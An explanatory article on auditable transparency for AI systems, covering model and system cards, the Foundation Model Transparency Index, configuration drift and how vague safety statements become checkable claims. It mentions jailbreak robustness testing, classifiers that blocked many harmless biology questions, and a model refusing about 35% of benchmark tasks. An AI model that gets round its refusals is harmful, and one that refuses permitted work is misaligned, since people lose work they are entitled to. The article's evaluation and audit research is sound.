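# Auditable transparency for AI systems: from published documentation to continuous, checkable evaluation

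## What transparency, documentation and audits are

Transparency means making information about an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the company that develops it, available to people outside the company. Most of this information comes in documents that developers write about their own products. These describe what a system is for, how it scored on tests, which risks the developer found and what it did about them. An audit is an independent, evidence-based check of a system or company against stated claims or standards. A developer can publish a lot without allowing an audit. Auditable transparency combines the two practices, with the developer releasing information in a form that lets outsiders test whether it is true, and whether it is still true months later, when the product may have changed.

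### The layers of an AI product

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a trained model, a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer adjusts the weights during training until the model produces useful text, then leaves them fixed until it replaces them with a new version. Users always reach the model through other layers. The developer starts each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language. Filters, usually smaller AI models called classifiers, scan requests and answers for dangerous material. Tools let the model search the web, run code or act in a user's accounts, and routing software decides which of several models answers each request. The developer can change any of these layers quickly, without changing the weights or telling anyone.

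Routing alone can make a product's name ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them in real time. Smaller versions of both take over once a user reaches a usage limit, so the name "GPT-5" covered at least four models. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as how often users switched models by hand. The share of questions sent to each model could therefore change while the name stayed the same.

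According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind Claude, built Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that passed certain biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some safeguards lifted. Two months later, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which had been blocking many harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related hand-offs by about 85%. By then, the hand-offs went to a different model, Opus 5. According to Anthropic's support pages, users can turn off the switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Somebody who asked Fable 5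 about a lab result in June and again in September could therefore have received answers from two different models.

Safety claims about an AI product cover the whole system, including the safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, on the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, lists three layers of protection against cyber abuse: the model's trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline misuse detection. Testing only the refusals does not measure the other two layers.

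Problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, showed how much the outer layers matter in spring 2026, when users complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. On April 16 the company added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers, in most cases, to 100.

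Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by April 20. Its tests had not reproduced the problems at first, and the new prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test only after they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. The company had told users about the lower effort setting in a dialog box, but it could not have told them about the bug before identifying it, which took over a week.

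*Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (InfoQ, 2026) points out that the model's weights and its API (the interface through which other companies' software reaches the model directly) did not change throughout the episode. An evaluator who tested the model through the API every day in March and April would have recorded nothing unusual. A change in prompts, filters, tools or routing that makes earlier test results misleading is usually called configuration drift. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the things auditors should monitor automatically, and warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

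### Evaluation, audit and auditability

Documentation is the written record of a system, whether or not the public reads it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments on what the record should include, and its *AI System Documentation* (2024) lists design choices, system controls, the make-up of the training data and test results for different versions. One commenter also wanted companies that deploy a system to log every change they made between development and deployment. NTIA agreed with commenters that developers should keep these records for the life of the system and some years beyond.

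An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. Brundage and colleagues distinguish it from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and their version of an audit includes both. They also reserve "transparency" for fully public disclosure, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses the word for private disclosure to a regulator. The broad definition above covers both uses.

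*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system, and of the processes that produce and maintain it, to be systematically and independently evaluated against set standards. This depends on things such as logs, traceable data and complete records. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. A company could show its logs to an auditor but not to the public, which would make its system auditable but not very transparent. It could also publish a long report whose figures no outsider can check. Some audits are internal, run by a company's own staff, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard these as credible, partly because the results are rarely shared outside the company.

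Suppose a developer tests its chatbot on 1,000 dangerous requests, finds that it refuses 98% of them, and publishes a write-up of the result. The test is an evaluation, the write-up is documentation, and publishing it is transparency. Readers still have to trust that the developer reported the number accurately.

Now an outside group obtains the 1,000 requests, the rule for grading the answers and access to the same version of the chatbot. It reruns the test and gets 97.6%. With a sample of that size, chance typically moves the result by about half a percentage point, so the rerun supports the claim for that version on that day. This is verification. The claim was auditable only because the developer provided the requests, the grading rule and the right version.

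The group then runs the same test every Monday on the product customers use. For five weeks the rate stays near 98%. In the sixth week it falls to 91% because the developer has rewritten the system prompt, a drop far larger than chance would explain. The original score was reported honestly and the outside check was done competently, but neither result describes the current product.

### From datasheets to verifiable claims

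The documents that developers now publish descend from a proposal to document datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine-learning datasets had no equivalent, and their flaws were turning up in products. In one example, a study found that three commercial programs for classifying gender from photographs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong for as many as 33% of darker-skinned women.

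A datasheet is a list of questions for the people who create a dataset: why they made it, who paid, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should use it for and who will maintain it. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to write the answers by hand, partly to make them reflect on their choices. They did not intend datasheets to verify or prove what a dataset contains, or to track versions, although a new version of the data should come with a new datasheet.

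*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to trained models. A model card is a record of one or two pages with nine sections, including basic details, intended use, choice of measures, test data, ethical considerations and caveats. Mainly, developers are expected to break results down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex together, because a good average can hide poor results for some groups. Companies did not have to reveal proprietary training methods, and Mitchell and colleagues accepted that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". Their two worked examples were single models with one task each, one detecting smiling faces and the other detecting toxic comments.

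A model card fits less well when a system combines several models with a lot of ordinary software. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) proposed the system card, an overview of a system's components, how they interact and what data they use. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) illustrates the need with an image classifier. The same type of classifier might help flag harmful content in one system and choose posts for a user's feed in another, and a card for the classifier would not tell a reader which. Meta's pilot card covered how Instagram ranks its feed. The company conceded that such a card could not be definitive because the systems keep changing, and said it would explore time stamps as a partial remedy. Developers of the most capable models have since adopted the name "system card"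 for the reports they issue with new releases, and many people use "model card" and "system card" for the same document.

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) compared this with air travel, where passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions behind airline safety more than on a manufacturer's publicity. It proposed that developers make verifiable claims, defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely, a looser standard than mathematical proof. For instance, a user might want to check a translation service's privacy promise, and a developer might want to know whether its competitors were cutting corners.

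Their ten recommendations covered institutions, software and hardware, including rewards for people who report flaws, better logs and secure chips. No established techniques existed for auditing AI systems, so they asked only for a task force to study how to conduct and fund outside audits, and suggested that future auditors could build on model cards and datasheets. They added that some important claims cannot be verified, and that being able to check claims would not by itself make developers behave responsibly.

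*Frontier AI Auditing*, published six years later with the same lead author, goes much further. It sets out a full design for outside audits of the leading AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels that grade how much confidence an audit gives. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can examine secret material and publish only the conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

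### What an outsider has to establish

How much an auditor can learn depends on their access to the system. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send the system inputs and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights, and train it further as an experiment. The researchers add a category of their own, outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code, data and details of deployment. These distinctions matter because of the layers described above. With black-box access alone, a tester who receives a refusal may be unable to tell whether it came from the model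 or from a filter in front of it.

With any of these kinds of access, someone who wants to rely on a developer's statement needs to know exactly what the developer claims, which system the claim is about, who measured it and how, and whether the result still holds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a typical statement, that the model is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals.

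Part of the claim is the percentage of attacks that the model refuses, out of a fixed set covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. The test uses the main model without the classifiers that protect the live product, so the percentage probably understates how hard the product is to abuse.

Part of the gap between Astra's scores and those of earlier GPT models comes from the design of the test. Other AI models wrote the attacks, with instructions to break the earlier models, and OpenAI says it expects those models to score lower. As a partial safeguard, half of the attacks came from an attacker model that had not helped generate Astra's training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation.

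OpenAI ran these tests itself, though it also mentions outside jailbreak testing. It published the card on September 3, 2026, and added six entries to the change log later that month. One entry, made nineteen days after publication, corrects scores on a set of health questions because OpenAI had misconfigured the test. None records a rerun of the jailbreak tests. A customer reading the card in October could learn how the model had scored without its safeguards around the time of launch, but not how the product then in service would score.

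## What published documentation contains and leaves out

Researchers have measured AI documentation in two main ways. Some score companies on whether they have published particular facts about their models. Others collect thousands of model cards or test results and count what is missing. Both kinds of study have found that developers are fairly open about what their models can do and what users may do with them. Developers publish much less about training data, how they ran their tests and what happens after release.

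### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known scoring project is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on which companies can build many products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover its use and effects. One indicator is whether the developer has published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what counts as an adequate answer and an example. Each adequate answer earns one point.

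The team contacted 23 companies in spring 2025 and asked each to write a report addressing every indicator for its flagship model. Seven agreed. The team used only public information to write reports for six more companies that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. An AI agent searched the same material in parallel. On average, for each company, the agent found useful information that the human researchers had missed on 13 indicators, and missed information they had found on eight. The remaining companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or did not reply. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

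Two researchers then scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to begin responding. Companies corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

A score therefore depends partly on how much work a company puts into the exercise. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, mostly because they released facts outsiders could not have found, such as how they organise their staff. They may also have been more open to begin with. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable weights, they averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

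### Results of the 2025 edition

The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The top three all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products.

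Scores varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Average share of points | Example of what an indicator covers |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Size and mix of languages |
| Usage data | 25% | How much people use the model |
| Computing power | 26% | Energy used in the final training run |
| Impact | 29% | Which large businesses use the model |
| Data acquisition | 31% | Main sources of licensed data |
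| Risks | 32% | Results of risk tests before release |
| Capabilities | 40% | Results of ability tests at release |
| Release | 69% | Change log and terms of use |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | Permitted and prohibited uses |

Eight companies earned no points for disclosing the properties of their training data. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although the press had widely reported licensing deals by other developers. Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as one reason companies withhold information about data, and competition as a reason they withhold information about computing power. These pressures do not fully explain what companies withhold, since IBM earned every point for the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. However, IBM may have less to lose from disclosure. It reported a total cost of $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model,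 and developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outside analysts believe took the most to train.

Developers that release a model's weights are not necessarily open about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of their flagship models, and all three scored below the average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

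The results on testing matter most to anyone checking a developer's claims. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, but only IBM made its risk tests repeatable. Three published evidence on how well their safety measures worked, but none gave outsiders the means to repeat those tests.

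No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions may have memorized the answers, so a high score can overstate how well it would handle new questions. The obvious way to find overlap is to search the training data for the test questions, but for most flagship models only the developer has that data.

### Comparing one year with another

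The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The project's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports the latest change as a 17-point fall and lists the December 2025 edition as the most recent.

Much of the fall comes from changes in what the researchers measured. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. Of the rest, 55 were new and 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. Some standards also rose. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

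The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 with an average score of 21.5, which lowered the overall average. The nine companies that appear in both years lost only five or six points on average. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, but IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. Even the comparison of these nine companies mixes old indicators with new ones.

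The rise from 2023 to 2024 has a similar weakness, because it came largely from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. The change still added to public knowledge, since companies used the reports to release new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

Individual answers give firmer evidence that some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had reported that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but later stopped giving a figure. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The size of the industry-wide decline in transparency is still uncertain.

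### Studies of model cards

The Index covers a small number of large companies, but most published models come from smaller developers, who usually share them on Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and data. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, covered 32,111 model cards there. Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but the cards varied greatly in how much useful information they contained. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) cites the survey as finding that fewer than 30% of cards contained test results.

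In an experiment, Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. If better documentation attracts users, developers have a commercial reason to write it.

Two years later, that incentive did not seem to have produced thorough cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75% had some safety information, but only 21% had an acceptable-use policy. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered safety and related subjects. The developer mattered far more, and cards from Meta and Google covered these subjects more heavily than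 those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

Chae and colleagues measured coverage by searching for keywords, so a stock disclaimer could count as much as a test result. Many cards contained only such a disclaimer, typically a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", and didn't describe any test, any failure the developer had seen or the conditions under which safeguards fail. No result would contradict such a warning, so nobody can check it.

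The cards also rarely explained how developers had used other models to train the one described. Developers often train a new model on text that an older model wrote, or on an older model's judgements of which answers are better. The new model can inherit the older model's behaviours, including what it refuses to discuss. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would record this information, together with usage policies and licences written for downloadable models.

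Inconsistent section names make model cards hard to compare, even when the information is there. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation they studied, which included 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Usage information alone appeared under 97 different names. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture and performance measures, while about 65% mentioned safety tests, often superficially.

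The same team then built an automated system to score documentation. For each item on a checklist, such as resistance to jailbreaks, the system searches the web for relevant material. Three language models independently label the item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the system uses the majority label. The items have different weights, and safety tests and critical risks together make up 45% of the total. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

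The largest gap concerned deceptive behaviour by models, an item worth four points per model. The 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points on it. They also lost 124 of 200 points on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

The companies with the best documentation, including xAI, scored about 80% on the automated checklist used by Mamirov and colleagues, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index had given xAI 14 out of 100. The scores differ partly because a third of the Index's points concern data, computing power and other resources, about which xAI disclosed almost nothing, while the checklist gives most weight to safety topics. The two projects also assessed different models, Grok 3 for the Index and the later Grok 4.1 for Mamirov and colleagues. A ranking of companies by transparency therefore depends heavily on which facts its makers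 consider important.

### Why a complete document does not settle a claim

A company could score 100 on the Index and still publish false figures. The researchers award a point when an answer contains the required information, but they do not rerun the company's tests or inspect its records. For example, IBM's answer on risk tests listed scores for seven kinds of harm, including 0.85 for discrimination. IBM would have earned the same point if the true figure had been 0.60. On a few indicators, a company can earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

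Accurate figures can also mislead, because the developer chooses which ones to publish. In its Llama 4 model card, Meta reported two totals for greenhouse gas emissions from training. The total was 1,999 tons when emissions were counted where the electricity was used, and zero when Meta's clean-energy purchases were taken into account. Most readers would be misled if a company published only the second figure, even though it is accurate.

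Developers have commercial reasons to be selective about what they publish. Wan and colleagues note that good results on ability tests help sell a product, while evidence of risks may help somebody sue the company. This fits the finding that 12 companies published ability tests and only four published risk tests at launch. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, also found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI, such as those for fairness and privacy.

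Readers could correct for some of this if they could repeat the tests, but the published methods usually lack the necessary detail. A language model's score depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and the maximum length of its answers. A low limit can cut a model off before it reaches its conclusion. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, would have developers state the test, the measure, the languages covered and how they prompted the model.

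In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked how often such details are available. They gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, testing software and other sources, and grouped them by model, test and measure. Of about 50,000 groups, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Temperature was missing in 94% and the length limit in 96%. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the test plan and limits were always missing.

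Developers' own reports omitted the most settings. Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairings of a model with a test. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none. Some of these gaps may come from how the database collects results, since it might miss a setting buried in a long technical report. Even so, anyone comparing published scores would have the same trouble finding the settings.

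Only 1.8% of the pairings had results from more than one party. When different organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The organisations may have used different settings, and the threshold does not account for chance, so these differences do not show that anyone reported a false score. But if the settings are missing, readers cannot tell an honest difference in method from an error or an exaggeration.

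Safety reports have the same weakness. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment in April 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute and another British research group evaluated the model independently. Outsiders still could not repeat the main safety tests, because many relied on internal methods and Anthropic had redacted important parts of the risk assessment. The paper credits Anthropic with making one test easier to repeat by using a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents instead of the live web. Repeatable tests are therefore possible, but developers decide whether to provide them.

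Documents also go out of date. All 13 companies in the 2025 Index published a change log, but six had not explained how they number and retire versions of their models, so a customer may struggle to tell which version a test result describes. Mamirov and colleagues argue that developers rarely update their documentation after major changes to a model's abilities or safeguards. A change to the system prompt or filters is even less likely to lead to a new report. The Index itself scored OpenAI on o3, the company's flagship in May 2025, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out in December.

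Some information should stay confidential. Google told the Index team that details of its training data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful material for future models to learn from. It also argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other facts, could help competitors reconstruct its methods. Publishing the questions from a safety test can spoil the test, since they may end up in the training data of later models.

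Companies can apply this argument too broadly. Anthropic's response used the same sentence about protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property" for 27 indicators. Yet eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues judged that disclosing this much detail does little or no harm to security. When secrecy is justified, a public document cannot include the evidence, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see it in private.

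### What documentation is good for

Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 studies of how people use documentation, and identified four ways it might still help. It could tell other developers what a system is suited to, help teams inside a company discuss risks, prompt people to think about ethics, and improve development and oversight in general. They caution that little evidence directly links documentation to better outcomes.

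The evidence that documentation helps practitioners deal with ethical problems is mixed. In one study, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical problems without prompting. Those without it often recognised similar problems once a researcher prompted them. Both groups struggled to work out what to do about them.

Documentation's benefits for internal discipline are easier to see. A team that has to justify a choice in writing may make it more carefully, and a record of failed attempts can save colleagues from repeating them. The Index provides some evidence that outside requests for documentation have similar effects. After the 2024 edition, some companies set up internal processes to produce their reports. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had voluntarily committed to protecting model weights had published nothing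 about how they did so. Wan and colleagues found more disclosure a year later, partly because their project had led companies to release new information.

Standard formats also make comparison possible. Because OpenAI had named its computing provider in answer to the same question a year earlier, researchers could show that it had stopped doing so. Reuel and colleagues found test scores that conflicted between reports, but only after they had matched up different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

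Auditors need documentation even if they do not trust it. A description of a system's purpose and known weaknesses helps them decide what to test, and a published score gives them a result to try to reproduce. Winecoff and Bogen add that some facts cannot be recovered from the system itself. An auditor can measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but testing will not reveal who approved its release, which objections they considered or how the company instructed its data labellers. If nobody recorded this at the time, it may be lost.

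### Why developers do it badly

Much poor documentation results from ordinary incentives. According to the studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, companies rarely make documentation a priority unless a regulator or a customer demands it. Employees expect more credit for building products than for describing them, and the documents they write often benefit a different team.

Under time pressure, some employees copy text from another system's documentation, even when it does not fit. Others leave questions blank or record only what they expect to need themselves. Many write everything at the end, when they have forgotten why they made particular decisions. Inside one company, a reader can fill these gaps by asking a colleague, and many practitioners only skim a document before arranging a meeting. A hospital or school using another company's model usually does not have that option.

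Many practitioners would like software to automate more of the documentation. Software can record version numbers and test scores automatically, but it has more trouble capturing the reasons for a decision, which people must write down. These written explanations are therefore the most likely to go out of date, though they often matter most for judging risks and holding people to account.

More recent research suggests that the problem starts before anyone writes a report. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations apply principles such as fairness and safety when they build and run AI systems. One of these, by Foalem and colleagues, examined 85 open-source projects that used software tools for fairness, privacy or explainability. The developers routinely logged technical information such as training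 progress and system performance, but they rarely logged fairness or privacy results, even though they had installed tools to produce them. Commercial developers may keep better records privately, but an auditor cannot assume that they do.

Nirujan and colleagues also found confusion over who should do the work. Engineers, legal staff and subject experts each understand part of the problem, and organisations often put no one in charge of defining the requirements and checking that the evidence exists. Developers are quick to adopt tools that help them right away. Zampetti and colleagues analysed 53,925 open-source projects and found that far more used simple experiment-tracking software than tools for checking a model after release.

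One proposed remedy is to build record-keeping into the software that releases new versions. The company writes its requirements as rules that a computer can check, for example that every new version must have a fairness test and a named person's approval. If either is missing, the software blocks the release. This would produce evidence as the work happens and remove the temptation to reconstruct it later. Many of the systems in the review are still designs or prototypes, and few researchers have tested them over long periods in working organisations.

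## How a safety statement becomes a claim that can be checked

System cards often summarise safety results in sentences too vague for any test to contradict. Anthropic writes in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "maintained high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests". OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". Both sentences summarise tests, but a reader would have to decide what counts as "high" or "significantly safer" before checking them.

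A simpler sentence of the same sort is "The model reliably refuses harmful requests." As an auditable claim, it might become: in its deployed configuration, version X gives a harmful answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests drawn from a stated population, according to a stated grader. The developer still has to fill in the details. For an imaginary chatbot, they might look like this:

| Element | Terms of the claim |
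|---|---|
| Subject | Version X, with the system prompt, filters, tools and routing that customers had on 1 March |
| Population | Requests for help with violent crime or cybercrime, drawn at random from a month of real conversations |
| Measure | Share of requests that receive usable help, according to a named AI grader whose accuracy people have checked |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Confidence | 95% |
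| Validity conditions | The claim lapses if the developer changes the model, system prompt, filters, tools or routing |
| Evidence | Every request, answer and grade, with the grader's instructions and the model's settings |
| Who may check | An outside auditor, who may draw a fresh sample and rerun the test |

### What goes wrong when an element is missing

If the subject of a safety claim is vague, a tester may measure the wrong system without noticing. This nearly happened on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer. The evaluators had to separate the tasks Fable 5 completed alone from those Opus 4.8 contributed to.

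The system prompt is also part of what a safety claim describes. Before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. It largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site. A business that uses the model through the API writes its own system prompt, so a good result on claude.ai might not apply to that business's customers.

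A rate of 1 in 1,000 can be impressive or meaningless depending on which requests the population includes. Suppose one in every 2,000 messages to a chatbot asks for dangerous help. If the claim covers all messages, the chatbot could give that help every time and still meet the 1-in-1,000 rate. A developer could also fill the test with blunt requests that almost any model would refuse.

Attackers who rarely succeed with a single request may still succeed often if they keep trying. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international group of government AI testing bodies, distinguishes a single try from a user asking the same thing in hundreds of ways. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who makes 700 attempts has about a 50% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50).

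Counting refusals is a poor measure on its own, because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) makes this point using existing tests for unnecessary refusals, which contain harmless requests with alarming wording. A developer should therefore pair the claim about refusals with one about how often the chatbot refuses harmless requests.

Somebody also has to decide which responses are harmful. Simple rules are unreliable for responses that open with a warning and then help anyway. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a study of more than 7 million responses, instead used two AI graders from different model families. On borderline responses, the graders agreed substantially more often on whether a response was safe or unsafe than on which of three finer categories it fit.

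A grader's mistakes matter a lot when the threshold is this low. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will report about 10 harmful answers per 1,000 from a chatbot that gives none. If it misses half of the harmful answers, a true rate of 1.8 per 1,000 will look like 0.9, and the chatbot will pass. The AAIMES guidance recommends that people check a sample of the grades, and that evaluators publish the grader's version and instructions.

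Without a threshold, no result can count against the claim. The threshold also needs a justification. If a chatbot receives 100,000 harmful requests a day and complies with just under 1 in 1,000 of them, it still gives nearly 100 harmful answers a day. That may be tolerable for insults but not for instructions for making a nerve agent.

If the developer omits the confidence level, readers may mistake luck for a real result. In an example from the AAIMES Network, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The problem is worse for very low rates. Even 1,000 tests without a harmful answer would not establish a rate below 1 in 1,000.

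Brundage and colleagues want every certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and to define which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation. These validity conditions stop a developer from quoting a result after the product has changed.

If the developer keeps only the final percentage as evidence, nobody can check for grading mistakes or repeat the test. Some evidence has to stay private because, for example, a set of test questions about weapons can itself be dangerous. In such cases, the AAIMES guidance suggests publishing how the evaluators built and validated the questions, possibly with invented examples.

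A developer can write a precise claim and then let nobody test it, or let an auditor rerun only the questions the developer chose. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and criteria for success.

### Construct validity and ecological validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named for. It has ecological validity if its conditions resemble real use. If a test lacks either kind of validity, an auditor who confirms a figure from it may learn very little about safety.

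HELM Safety, a popular public leaderboard hosted by Stanford University, shows how construct validity can fail. It tests whether models refuse four sets of harmful requests. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether the scores measure a single tendency to refuse. On three of the sets, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, too high to distinguish the models. Only the fourth set, HarmBench, with an average of 67%, separated them.

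HarmBench contains 400 items. About half are direct harmful requests, a quarter place the request inside a longer scenario, and a quarter ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers analysed the results of 81 models with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a basic version, the probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the item and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If HarmBench measures one thing, a single θ for each model should predict its results on every item.

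Stewart and colleagues compared this with a version in which each model has three values of θ, one for each type of item. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted both versions to the rest and used them to predict the hidden results. The prediction error was 0.258 with three values of θ and 0.322 for the best version with one. Copyright items stood out most. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, and much less on whether it recognises a harmful request.

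As a result, a model that reproduces protected text on 40 items gets the same score as one that helps with 40 dangerous requests. A single score can also mislead people comparing companies. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall score, the two groups still performed differently on 13 items. When they matched the models within each type of item instead, the groups differed on only one, although this method cannot rule out real differences between the companies.

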